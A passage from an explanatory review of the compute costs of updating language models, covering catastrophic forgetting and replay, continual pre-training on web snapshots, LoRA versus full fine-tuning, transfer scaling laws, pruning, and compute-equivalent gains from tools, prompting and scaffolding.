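Training a model only on new text can overwrite what it learned earlier, because the new training adjusts the same weights that hold the old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

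*TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives an extreme example. Ganguli trained a network with the design of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on prose and then on Python code. When prompted with "The history of artificial intelligence began in", the network continued with Python import statements. Ganguli had started from random weights and trained it on only about half a billion tokens of prose, so its ability to write prose was probably much more fragile than a commercial model's.

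Replay is the most direct remedy, because the model keeps practising on old material while it learns the new.

A second remedy is to adjust the learning rate. Developers lower it over a run, so a finished model hardly changes if training resumes at the final rate. Raising it lets the model learn the new text but also disturbs more of the old knowledge. The developer has to find a rate that balances the two, and probably a lower one for each later update.

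Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective for moving away from the old model. One version, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much the model's performance on old data depends on each weight, and penalises changes to the important weights most. Another, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues also describe methods that freeze the old weights and add new components for new material. They consider these best suited to fine-tuning, and find that replay is still competitive at the scale of pre-training, even though it requires storing old data.

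A network that has trained for a long time can also develop the opposite problem, called loss of plasticity, in which it learns more slowly than a fresh network and may end up less accurate. A method that only prevents forgetting can make this worse, since the surest way to preserve old knowledge is to stop the weights from changing.

### Matching a retrained model for less compute

*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) examines how much compute a developer can save by reusing an old model when all the old data is still available. The experiments used image classifiers, which are far smaller than modern language models. In the main experiment, a network had learned 70 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images. It then had to learn the other 30 without getting worse at the first 70.

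A network that simply continued training on all the pictures learned about as slowly as one started from scratch, and peaked at 65.3% accuracy compared with 65.9%.

The team then made four changes. They shrank the old weights to 40% of their values and added a little random noise, which restored some plasticity. They added a penalty for moving the weights far from their random starting values. They showed the network fewer of the old pictures it found easiest or hardest, since it had little left to learn from either. Finally, they lowered the learning rate over fewer steps. With these changes, the network matched the accuracy of training from scratch with 2.7 times less compute. On four other sets of images, with a learning-rate schedule half the usual length, it used 2.2 to 3.1 times less compute.

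Some of the benefit came from the weight penalty, which can be used without the old model. With a schedule a quarter of the usual length, the saving on CIFAR-100 reached 5.3 times, but it fell to 4.3 times when the network trained from scratch also used the penalty. The quarter-length schedule no longer matched retraining when new categories made up half or more of the total.

A constant 2.7-fold saving reduces the running total from 78 to 29, but the total still grows quadratically. It would grow linearly only if the saving kept increasing as the history lengthened. Verwimp and colleagues found that the saving did increase with each update when they added five categories at a time, ten times over. But ten updates is a short history, and the result may not carry over to language models.

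### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested a much longer series of updates on language models. They used 114 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a public archive, collected from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it 113 times, with about 2.9 billion tokens each time. The whole run used 440 billion tokens.

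For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, each on text from all the snapshots available by then. The last used 220 billion tokens, and the seven together used 1.16 trillion.

The table shows the average loss on older text and on text from the same month as each update, relative to the model retrained in July 2024. Lower loss is better. The last column shows the final model's average accuracy on 22 general tests of knowledge and language.

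| Method | Tokens in total | Loss on older text | Loss on current text | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 440 billion | +0.082 | −0.011 | 49.6 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | +0.001 | +0.044 | 49.4 |
| Half replay | 440 billion | +0.007 | +0.007 | 50.1 |
| Half replay, lower learning rate each month | 440 billion | −0.002 | +0.016 | 49.3 |
| Seven models from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | +0.037 | 50.6 |

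Without replay, the model kept up with current text, but its loss on older text rose by 0.082. This is a substantial rise. By comparison, doubling the text in a continual run from 220 to 440 billion tokens lowered the loss on current text by about 0.04.

Giving every past month an equal share of the training text almost eliminated forgetting, but left little room for new material. Each update had a fixed budget, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the text was new. In the running totals above, replay required extra compute, whereas here it reduced new learning.

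Continual training with half replay and a falling learning rate matched the retrained models on older text, using 2.6 times less compute. It did better on current text, partly because the retrained models were up to two years out of date. This is the best evidence here that the linear total is achievable. By the end, each earlier month supplied only about 13 million tokens of replay per update, which was still enough to prevent forgetting on general web text. But the learning rate can't keep falling forever, because the model would stop learning, and the decline already slightly hurt its performance on current text.

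The factor of 2.6 depends heavily on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. Retraining at all 114 snapshots on the same terms would have taken about 19 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the continual run. A developer who needed only the July 2024 model could have trained it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run, and it would have had a higher general score. When Li and colleagues gave the continual runs only 220 billion tokens, those runs still did worse than models retrained on the same amount of text. Continual training is therefore worthwhile for a developer who needs a series of current models, but not necessarily for one who needs a single good model.

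The right amount of replay also depends on the subject. Replay made the model worse on the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the old text predated the library. It helped with NumPy, an older library that appeared most in the early snapshots. No single method beat retraining on every test.

### Replay or a larger model

A developer with spare compute could use it for replay or for a larger network. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* compares the two in models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion of French, then 100 billion of German.

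Without replay, a model of 560 million parameters finished with a loss of about 3.3 across the three languages. Half replay lowered this to about 3.0, close to the loss of a model almost twice the size without replay. Across all sizes, a quarter replay was a better use of compute than a larger model, but increasing replay from a quarter to a half was not.

The researchers also tried a technique that adds almost no compute. Every 500 training steps, they moved the weights nine-tenths of the way back to where they had been 500 steps earlier, which favours changes that help with both old and new text. Combined with half replay, this gave the 6-billion-parameter model an average of 77.1 on three tests, compared with 72.6 for a model trained from scratch on all three languages together. The researchers call this result unexpected and suggest that learning the languages in sequence may have worked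 as a kind of curriculum. Three tests are too few to conclude that continual training generally produces better models.

### Methods that save less than they promise

Much of the research on continual learning is about saving storage, but model developers are not short of storage. Verwimp and colleagues estimate that the hard disks for a large image collection cost about a fiftieth as much as training one large model on it once. A method that stores very little old data but takes as much compute as retraining does not meaningfully reduce the cost of updating a model. Storage-saving methods are still useful when privacy rules or expiring licences make old data unavailable.

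When researchers limit compute instead, simple methods tend to do well. Verwimp and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Prabhu and others in which ordinary replay beat the alternatives under a compute limit, and later work, including a 2023 study by Harun and others, that improved on this by refining replay. In the web experiment, learning without forgetting needed an extra copy of the model and more running time, yet its results were almost identical to those of plain training without replay. Elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting somewhat, but the model learned the new text less well. Li and colleagues didn't account for the extra running time of either method, so the comparison favored both methods.

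Ganguli claims in a preprint to have nearly eliminated forgetting without replay by adding a component to the network, but does not disclose how the component works, so the claim is hard to check. In the best result, the model also started from Meta's trained weights, while the baseline started from random ones. When both started from random weights, the method reduced forgetting by a factor of about four, which is a large improvement but well short of eliminating it.

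A developer can also try to get more from each new token by choosing the text carefully. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* to improve TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, at medicine. For each candidate document, they estimated which weights it would change and how much the model's existing abilities depended on those weights. They then selected a varied set of documents to teach the model something new without damaging much of what it knew.

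One billion tokens chosen this way gave better results than ten billion tokens of ordinary training with replay. The saving looks smaller once the work of choosing the tokens is counted.

| Measure | Replay | Selected text | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 billion | 1 billion | 10 times |
| Compute, including selection | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5.7 times |
| Processor time, including selection | 271 hours | 69 hours | 3.9 times |

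The first drop, from 10 to 5.7, comes from processing documents that the selector later rejects. The second occurs because the selector has to analyse documents one at a time, whereas ordinary training packs them together to keep the processors busy. In the team's 4-billion-token run, training performed about 4.5 times as many operations per processor-hour as the stage that estimated how much the model's existing abilities depended on each weight. If each token took as long as in the replay run, training on the billion selected tokens would take about 27 of the 69 hours, so selection took most of the time.

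Even the 3.9-fold saving comes from a comparison with a weak baseline. The replay run lowered the model's score on medical questions by 2 points, whereas the selected text raised it by 3. The comparison is a fair test of which method to use, but it doesn't show how much ordinary training would be needed to match that improvement, since no replay run did. The selector was still worth using in this experiment, but its tenfold reduction in tokens isn't a tenfold reduction in cost.

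### How often to retrain

A developer can also save compute by retraining less often. Without a starting corpus, retraining after every third update instead of after each one reduces the twelve-update total from 78 to 30, and retraining after every sixth reduces it to 18. For a fixed interval of *k* updates, the total is T(T/k + 1)/2, which is smaller but still grows quadratically with T.

Total cost grows linearly with the corpus if the developer retrains only when the corpus has doubled. Retraining at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units costs 31 in total, and the total never reaches twice the cost of the latest run. But the waits get longer. A developer with 100 units of text and one new unit a month would wait more than eight years for the first doubling.

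Continual training can fill those gaps. In this example, 100 monthly updates with half replay take 200 units, and one retraining at the end takes another 200. Retraining every month instead would take 15,050. This combination works only if the model stays good enough through eight years of updates. Li and colleagues tested roughly that span, but only with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

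How long a developer can afford to wait depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. If each retraining costs *R*, and the monthly harm from an outdated model grows by *s* with each month of its age, then retraining every *k* months costs R/k + s·k/2 a month on average. This is lowest when

k = √(2R/s).

The best interval between retrainings doubles if retraining becomes four times as expensive, and halves for a subject where the harm from an outdated model grows four times as fast.

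Li and colleagues' results give some idea of how much *s* varies. The model with half replay and a falling learning rate had a loss 0.14 higher on future web text than on current text, averaged over all later months. The gap was 0.10 for news and 0.05 for Wikipedia. A single retraining interval would therefore be too long for some uses and needlessly short for others.

### Why developers still retrain

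Developers sometimes start again even when continual training would cost much less for a series of updates, partly out of caution. Verwimp and colleagues note that companies are often unwilling to accept any loss of performance, and retraining on all the data is the familiar way to avoid it.

A more basic reason is that developers usually want a better model as well as a more current one, and additional text can improve a model of fixed size only so much. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 3 billion parameters and 220 billion training tokens has a data penalty of about 0.15 and a size penalty of about 0.24. Unlimited new text would remove only the data penalty. Doubling the text to 440 billion tokens should lower the loss by about 0.03, close to the 0.04 improvement that Li and colleagues measured on current text. The formula was fitted to different text, so the agreement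 is only rough, but it suggests that their small model had limited room left to improve.

A larger network needs many more weights than the old model can supply. Developers can expand a network, but the old weights save little when the next run is far larger. A new architecture creates a similar problem, since weights trained for one architecture may have no counterpart in another. So does a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Li and colleagues kept the same tokenizer for all eleven years and list this as a limitation, because language changes and a different tokenizer might suit later text better.

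A developer who has found a much better way to filter or mix its training text also has reason to retrain from scratch, because continual training on the better text may not fully undo the effects of the earlier text. Li and colleagues' initial model, trained only on text from May 2013, had a general score of 48.5. Training it further on all the later months at once raised the score to 49.9, while a model trained from scratch on all the months reached 50.6. The 0.7-point gap is small, and random variation between runs could explain part of it.

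None of the methods that Li and colleagues tried at 440 billion tokens raised the general score above 50.1, even after eleven years of new material and four times the original amount of training. Retraining at the same size did only half a point better. Either approach could keep the 3-billion-parameter model up to date, but making it much more capable would probably have taken a larger network.

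## Fine-tuning a trained model for a new task

Continual training keeps a general model up to date, while fine-tuning suits a developer who wants an existing model to do one thing well, such as writing Python or translating into German. The developer may have only a modest amount of suitable data.

The 6ND rule also applies to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶), or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is a thirty-thousandth of its pre-training compute. Each token takes as much compute as it did in pre-training, so the run takes less compute only because it uses fewer tokens. Compute rises in proportion to the data, so the compute needed for a given improvement depends on how much each further token improves the model.

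### What LoRA saves

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. This takes much more memory than running the model, because the training program has to store the latest adjustment for each weight and running averages of earlier adjustments. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new copy of the model for every task.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. Most of a network's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀:

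W = W₀ + B·A.

W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. Hu's team supposed that adapting to a new task changes the weights in only a few independent directions, so a small rank should be enough. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

In GPT-3, a typical matrix of this kind has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights. At rank 4, B and A have 12,288 × 4 weights each, for a total of 98,304, which is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, so the reduction across the whole model was even larger.

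| Cost for GPT-3 | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory during training | 1.2 TB | 350 GB | 3.4 times |
| File for one adapted version | 350 GB | 35 MB | 10,000 times |
| Storage for 100 adapted versions | 35 TB | 354 GB | 99 times |
| Tokens per second per processor | 32.5 | 43.1 | 1.3 times faster |

LoRA reduces storage enormously, memory by about two-thirds, and training time by only a quarter. The saving in time is small because LoRA skips only half of the backward pass, which accounts for 4N of the 6N operations per token. It skips the half that calculates an adjustment for each original weight. It still needs the half that carries the error back through the layers, because its small matrices sit at every level of the network.

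*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the compute needed for full fine-tuning and LoRA on a square matrix of width *w*. Full fine-tuning takes 3*w*² multiply-and-add steps per token, and LoRA takes 2*w*² + 6*wr*, where *r* is LoRA's rank. LoRA therefore uses 2/3 + 2*r*/*w* as much compute as full fine-tuning. This is almost exactly two-thirds for GPT-3 at rank 4, and 79% for a matrix of width 4,096 at rank 256.

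LoRA can also need more training steps to reach the same result. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to reason further and further ahead. To reach the target at rank 8, LoRA took 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning and used 0.95 times the compute. At rank 64, it took 1.13 times as many steps and used 0.85 times the compute. Each figure comes from a single run. Even so, developers shouldn't expect LoRA to save much compute.

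### How much LoRA gives up

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning. Later comparisons were less favourable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. Rank 256 closed the gap for training on instructions and answers, but not for continued pre-training on large amounts of text.

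The amount of data probably explains much of this disagreement. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as it was applied to all the layers and the data did not exceed what the small matrices could hold. With more data than that, learning slowed. The article cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that ordinary training text contains about 1 bit of unpredictable information per token. A rank-256 adapter (the set of added matrices) for Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion weights, so on these figures it could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens, which is plenty for most fine-tuning but very little for pre-training.

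*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 72 matched comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning across nine models. LoRA never achieved a lower loss, but it delivered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% as many weights. The two methods need different learning rates. The best rate for LoRA was typically about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in these experiments, and about 10 times in Thinking Machines' experiments. An older study that used similar rates for both could easily have made LoRA look worse than it is.

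LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't interchangeable, even when they achieve equal scores. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA keeps a model closer to its pre-trained knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely.

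### From English to Python

How much new data does pre-training save? Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a study from OpenAI, answered this for one pair of subjects. They trained models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and others after pre-training on English text. For each pre-trained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted

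D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38,

where D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, in characters, and *N* is the number of parameters.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is 9.7 and N^0.38 is 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pre-training on English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the developer had. The team's chart of measurements for this model shows a ratio nearer 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of about two.

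The same calculation with more Python gives:

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |
| 300 million | 494 million | 1.6 |

The ratio D_T/D_F is proportional to 1/D_F^0.82, so each tenfold increase in Python divides it by 6.6. The absolute saving still grows, but ever more slowly. At about 550 million characters, pre-training saves only as much Python as the developer already has. The last row of the table may lie outside the formula's range, since Hernandez and colleagues fitted it only to cases with less than a tenth of the Python that a model of that size could make good use of.

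As long as transferred data make up nearly all of the effective total, doubling that total takes 2^(1/0.18), or about 47, times as much Python. A model trained from scratch needs only twice as much. Fine-tuning starts far ahead, but the amount of training it needs then rises as roughly the 5.6th power of effective data. For a model of fixed size trained from scratch, that amount rises in proportion to effective data.

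A larger model benefits more from the same pre-training. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same effect as using 100 times as much Python data. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that the benefit of pre-training also grew with model size in particle physics, across the twelve sizes tested.

The content of the pre-training data also matters. When half of that data was code in other programming languages, the exponent on model size stayed at 0.38, but the other constants changed. With these constants, the ratio in the worked example rises from 475 to about 1,800.

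Not every later formula has this shrinking ratio. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses

L = (G + A·p^−α)·f^−β + E,

where *p* is the number of pre-training tokens plus one, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting this loss equal to the loss without pre-training shows that pre-training multiplies the fine-tuning data by ((G + A)/(G + A·p^−α))^(1/β). That factor doesn't contain *f*, so pre-training would be just as valuable in proportion however much data the developer had. This may be a fair approximation over a limited range. It can't be right for very large datasets, because in several experiments the benefit not only shrank but turned into a loss.

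### When pre-training becomes a handicap

Hernandez and colleagues found that one of their smallest models, with 1 million parameters, did better starting from random weights than after pre-training on English when it was trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. Giving the pre-trained model still more Python didn't help. Some small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of their size needed to learn nearly all it could.

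The team called this ossification. Pre-training had fitted the weights to English, and further training could not fully undo that. The effect resembles the loss of plasticity that can occur in continual training.

It is unclear how general the effect is. Hernandez's team chose their training settings for learning English from scratch, and they acknowledged that better settings might have removed the pre-trained models' disadvantage. They also thought that large models might behave differently. Verwimp's image classifiers regained some plasticity after the researchers shrank the old weights and added noise, which suggests that at least part of the disadvantage can be reversed.

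### A larger base model or more data

A developer who wants a better fine-tuned model can improve the base model or collect more examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared the options at Google, using models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation. They fitted

L = A/(X^α · D_f^β) + E,

where *L* is perplexity (the exponential of the loss), D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples and *X* is whichever other factor they varied. The table converts their exponents into the fall in reducible perplexity, the part above the floor E, from doubling each factor.

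| Factor doubled | English to German, full | English to German, LoRA | Summaries, full | Summaries, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the base model | 30% | 22% | 15% | 7% |
| Pre-training data | 14% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning data | 10% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Size of the adapter | – | about 0 | – | about 0 |

Enlarging the base model was the most efficient use of added compute in every column. Doubling either the model's size or the number of examples doubles the compute for fine-tuning, so on the German task with full fine-tuning, the same increase in compute was three times as effective when used for a larger model as when used for more examples. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) finds a smaller advantage in models that search for relevant documents, where enlarging the base model was about 1.46 times as efficient a use of fine-tuning compute as adding data.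 That figure excludes the compute used to pre-train the larger model, as such comparisons usually do.

Some of Zhang's findings now need qualifying. To vary the amount of pre-training data, the team used models saved partway through a single run. As in Kaplan's experiments, this makes the models trained on less text look worse than they should, so the second row may overstate the benefit of more pre-training data. Zhang's LoRA runs used at most 100,000 examples, probably too few for a larger adapter to help much, which may explain why the last row seems to conflict with later evidence that rank matters.

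Zhang's advice is still sensible. A developer with a few thousand examples should start with LoRA or a similar method, but with millions, full fine-tuning is likely to do better. The point at which full fine-tuning overtakes the other methods varied so much between tasks that a developer would have to find it by experiment.

### Making scarce examples go further

The previous section described replay as a way to prevent forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the new task. They trained models of 150 million parameters for a total of 4 billion tokens, using general web text and 4 million tokens from a target subject. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning stage had the same effect as 1.09 times as much target data for code, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.87 times for following instructions.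 Replay also helped models of 8 billion parameters, improving website navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%.

Mixing a fixed set of examples with an equal amount of replay data doubles the compute, as it does in continual training, but helps less than doubling the number of examples would. This is worthwhile when examples are expensive and compute is cheap, as is usually the case in fine-tuning.

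Kotha and Liang also found that training on the target data at the end of the original run, as the learning rate came down, took fewer examples than fine-tuning the finished model. Fine-tuning needed 2.8 times as many examples for following instructions, 6.4 times as many for mathematics and 9.9 times as many for code. Moving some of the target data to an earlier stage of training brought further gains in two of the three subjects. Developers who have only the finished model can't use either method, so the researchers asked companies to release versions saved before the learning rate comes down.

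### Where training from scratch overtakes

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) directly measured when models trained from scratch overtake fine-tuned ones. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on one language at a time, starting either from random weights or from a checkpoint already trained on many languages. The fine-tuned models were better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

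The researchers also fitted the crossover across model sizes, as

C = 1,113,708 · N^1.65,

where *C* is the training compute at which the two routes are equal. A chart caption in the paper gives a coefficient about nine times larger, but only this one fits the measured range. For 2 billion parameters, it gives 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 206 billion tokens. Doubling the model's size multiplies the crossover compute by 3.1 and the number of tokens by 1.6.

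At the crossover of 206 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model has seen about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio. A developer who followed the Chinchilla advice would stop well before that point and would do better to fine-tune. But developers often train small models for longer than the advice suggests, because small models are cheap to run, and they could well pass the crossover.

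Fine-tuning therefore stops saving compute when the developer has enough data on the new subject, and enough compute, to train a model of that size thoroughly on that subject alone. Few specialised tasks have close to 144 billion tokens of data. The threshold depends on the base model, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a different mixture of languages or a longer pre-training run would change it. They do not explain why the fine-tuned models fall behind, and their formula ignores the effect of repeating text, although training on smaller languages would require many repetitions.

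### The bill for pre-training

All these comparisons exclude the compute used to train the base model. Hernandez and colleagues note that their compute results ignore pre-training and that this makes sense for someone using an existing model, but the obvious objection is that someone had to train that model first.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared training from scratch with pruning, a form of adaptation that removes part of a large model and retrains what is left. They pre-trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, cut it to about 4.5 billion parameters by several methods, and retrained each result on another 50 billion tokens. The pruned models averaged 64% to 68% on eight tests, while models of the same design trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens averaged 58% to 62%.

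When the researchers then trained the from-scratch models on all 250 billion tokens, most of the advantage disappeared. Of the four methods that remove whole components such as layers, two did worse than training from scratch, by 1.2 and 1.8 points, and two did better, by 0.6 and 1.4. Methods that remove individual weights mostly stayed ahead, but the models they produce run little faster on ordinary hardware.

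Comparing pruning and training from scratch at equal token counts still favours pruning, because each pre-training token passed through the larger model and so took more compute. By the 6ND rule, the whole process, including pre-training the large model, takes about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP for the methods that remove whole components, while training the small model from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pruning therefore uses 1.6 times as much compute as training from scratch if the large model's pre-training is included, and a fifth as much if it isn't.

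Whether to count the cost of pre-training depends on who is adapting the model. A hospital that downloads an open model can ignore it as a sunk cost. A company that trains a base model in order to adapt it has to count it, but can spread it over all the adapted versions. If pre-training costs *P*, each adaptation costs *F* and each model trained from scratch would cost *S*, adaptation is cheaper overall once the number of versions exceeds P/(S − F). With the pruning figures, that is 9.6/(6.75 − 1.35), or about 1.8, so adaptation is cheaper once there are two small models. A popular base model may have thousands of adapted versions, in which case pre-training adds very little to the cost of each.

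Better base models are still needed even when the cost is shared. On Zhang's German task, halving the reducible perplexity would take about 100 times as many examples. A base model 3.8 times as large would also halve it, with no new examples, but would cost 3.8 times as much to pre-train on the same text.

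## Improving a model through tools, prompts and scaffolding

A developer can also improve a trained model by changing how it is used. A calculator, a better prompt or a program that makes the model check its work can raise performance while the weights stay the same or change only slightly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published examples and estimated how much more pre-training compute would produce the same improvement as each technique. They called this the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). A technique that helps as much as using five times the pre-training compute has a CEG of 5.

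### Five kinds of improvement

The first kind of improvement gives the model tools. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train.

Prompting changes the text the model receives. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On a set of school mathematics problems, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than enlarging it to 540 billion parameters did.

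Scaffolding is a program that organises the model's work, for example by splitting up a task or passing information between copies of the model. One such program, LATS, had GPT-3.5 write code, test it, analyse its failures and try alternatives in a branching search. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on a set of short programming problems than GPT-4 did with a simple prompt.

A developer can also generate several answers and choose among them. In one experiment, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each math problem, and a copy fine-tuned to judge solutions picked the best. Together they solved more problems than a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to solve them directly.

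The last kind of improvement is better fine-tuning data. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers, which it cleaned in a way that preserved the formulas. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM on competition mathematics.

| Kind | Example | CEG | One-off compute, as a share of pre-training | Inference compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
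| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | about 9 | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choice among answers | Trained judge | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning data | Minerva | over 67 | about 10% | unchanged |

### Estimating compute-equivalent gain

To estimate the gain from a technique, a researcher measures the score of a model trained with compute C, both without and with the technique. The researcher then estimates C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C.

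Estimating C′ is hard because usually nobody has trained a model that reaches exactly that score. Davidson's team ran no experiments of their own and often settled for a lower bound. If a small model with the technique beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's.

When there are scores for several plain models, a researcher can fit a line through them. If tenfold compute adds *b* points and the technique adds Δ points, then

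CEG = 10^(Δ/b).

If ten times the compute adds ten points and a technique adds seven, the technique's gain is 10^0.7, or about 5. The survey applied the same reasoning to a model that judges mathematics solutions, whose trainers had marked every step instead of only the final answer. Marking every step raised the score by 8 points. In the same experiments, 200 times the compute raised it by 20 points, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

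Because *b* is in the exponent, small errors in it can change the estimate greatly. If tenfold compute adds five points, a seven-point improvement is equivalent to 25 times the compute. If tenfold compute adds only two points, the same improvement is equivalent to more than 3,000 times. A very high CEG may therefore mean only that extra pre-training hardly helps on that test. For Minerva on competition mathematics, the straight-line method gave a CEG of 1,700 from the new data, and 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. The researchers found some of these estimates implausibly high.

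An inefficiently trained comparison model also inflates the gain. Every PaLM model was trained on 780 billion tokens, which is about 13 tokens per parameter for the 62-billion-parameter version but only 1.4 for the 540-billion version. The larger model would have scored higher if it had been trained on enough text, so the gain of 9 for chain of thought is probably too high. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a family of models they expected to be better trained. On seven of eight tests, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave no usable estimate because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Most of these tests involved little mathematics, which probably also lowered the gain.

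### Cheap improvements and their hidden costs

Epoch AI's summary of the study puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. The one-off compute was under 10% of pre-training in every case and often under 0.1%. Most techniques left inference compute unchanged, but some raised it by up to about 100-fold. The full paper gives a figure of 200-fold for the trained judge.

Davidson's team cites an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. A technique at 0.1% of that would cost $50,000. If its gain were 10, the improved model would perform as well on the benchmark in question as one trained with $500 million of compute. This example does not establish that adaptation generally costs thousands of times less than retraining.

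Part of that difference comes from what the estimates leave out. Marking every step for the mathematics judge took 800,000 labels. At five seconds each, that is over 1,100 hours of human work, but the table lists only the compute, which was 0.001% of the compute used in pre-training. Another technique in the survey fine-tunes a small model on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 2.5% of the small model's pre-training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger models, and the method cannot improve the best existing model.

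### Separate steps, with no cost curve

Showing how cost grows with capability requires measuring the same technique at several levels of spending. The survey has only one measurement for most techniques, so even an accurate price for each would not show this growth. Techniques with higher gains did tend to cost more, but they are different methods tested on different problems, so a line fitted through them would mean little.

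One exception is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generates many candidate programs for each problem. Its 300-million-parameter model with a million candidates per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. In this single comparison, generating 1,000 times as many candidates more than made up for the difference in training compute.

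A technique with a fixed gain reduces the compute needed for every level of capability by the same factor, but the compute needed still grows at the same rate from one level to the next. Suppose each additional ten points of capability requires ten times the compute. A technique with a gain of 10 then cuts the compute needed for every level to a tenth, so the same amount of compute yields ten more points. The next ten points still require ten times the compute. To keep improving through techniques alone, researchers would have to find another tenfold gain for every ten points.

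The way cost grows changes if the gain from a technique depends on model size. The survey found some signs that it does, since chain of thought and tool use often helped larger models more. But in the re-estimate, the benefit of chain of thought barely changed between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters on most tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* examines the same question for training methods through experiments on a scaled-down GPT-2. Davidson's team recommended controlled experiments for the techniques in their survey as well.

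### Gains on one benchmark at a time

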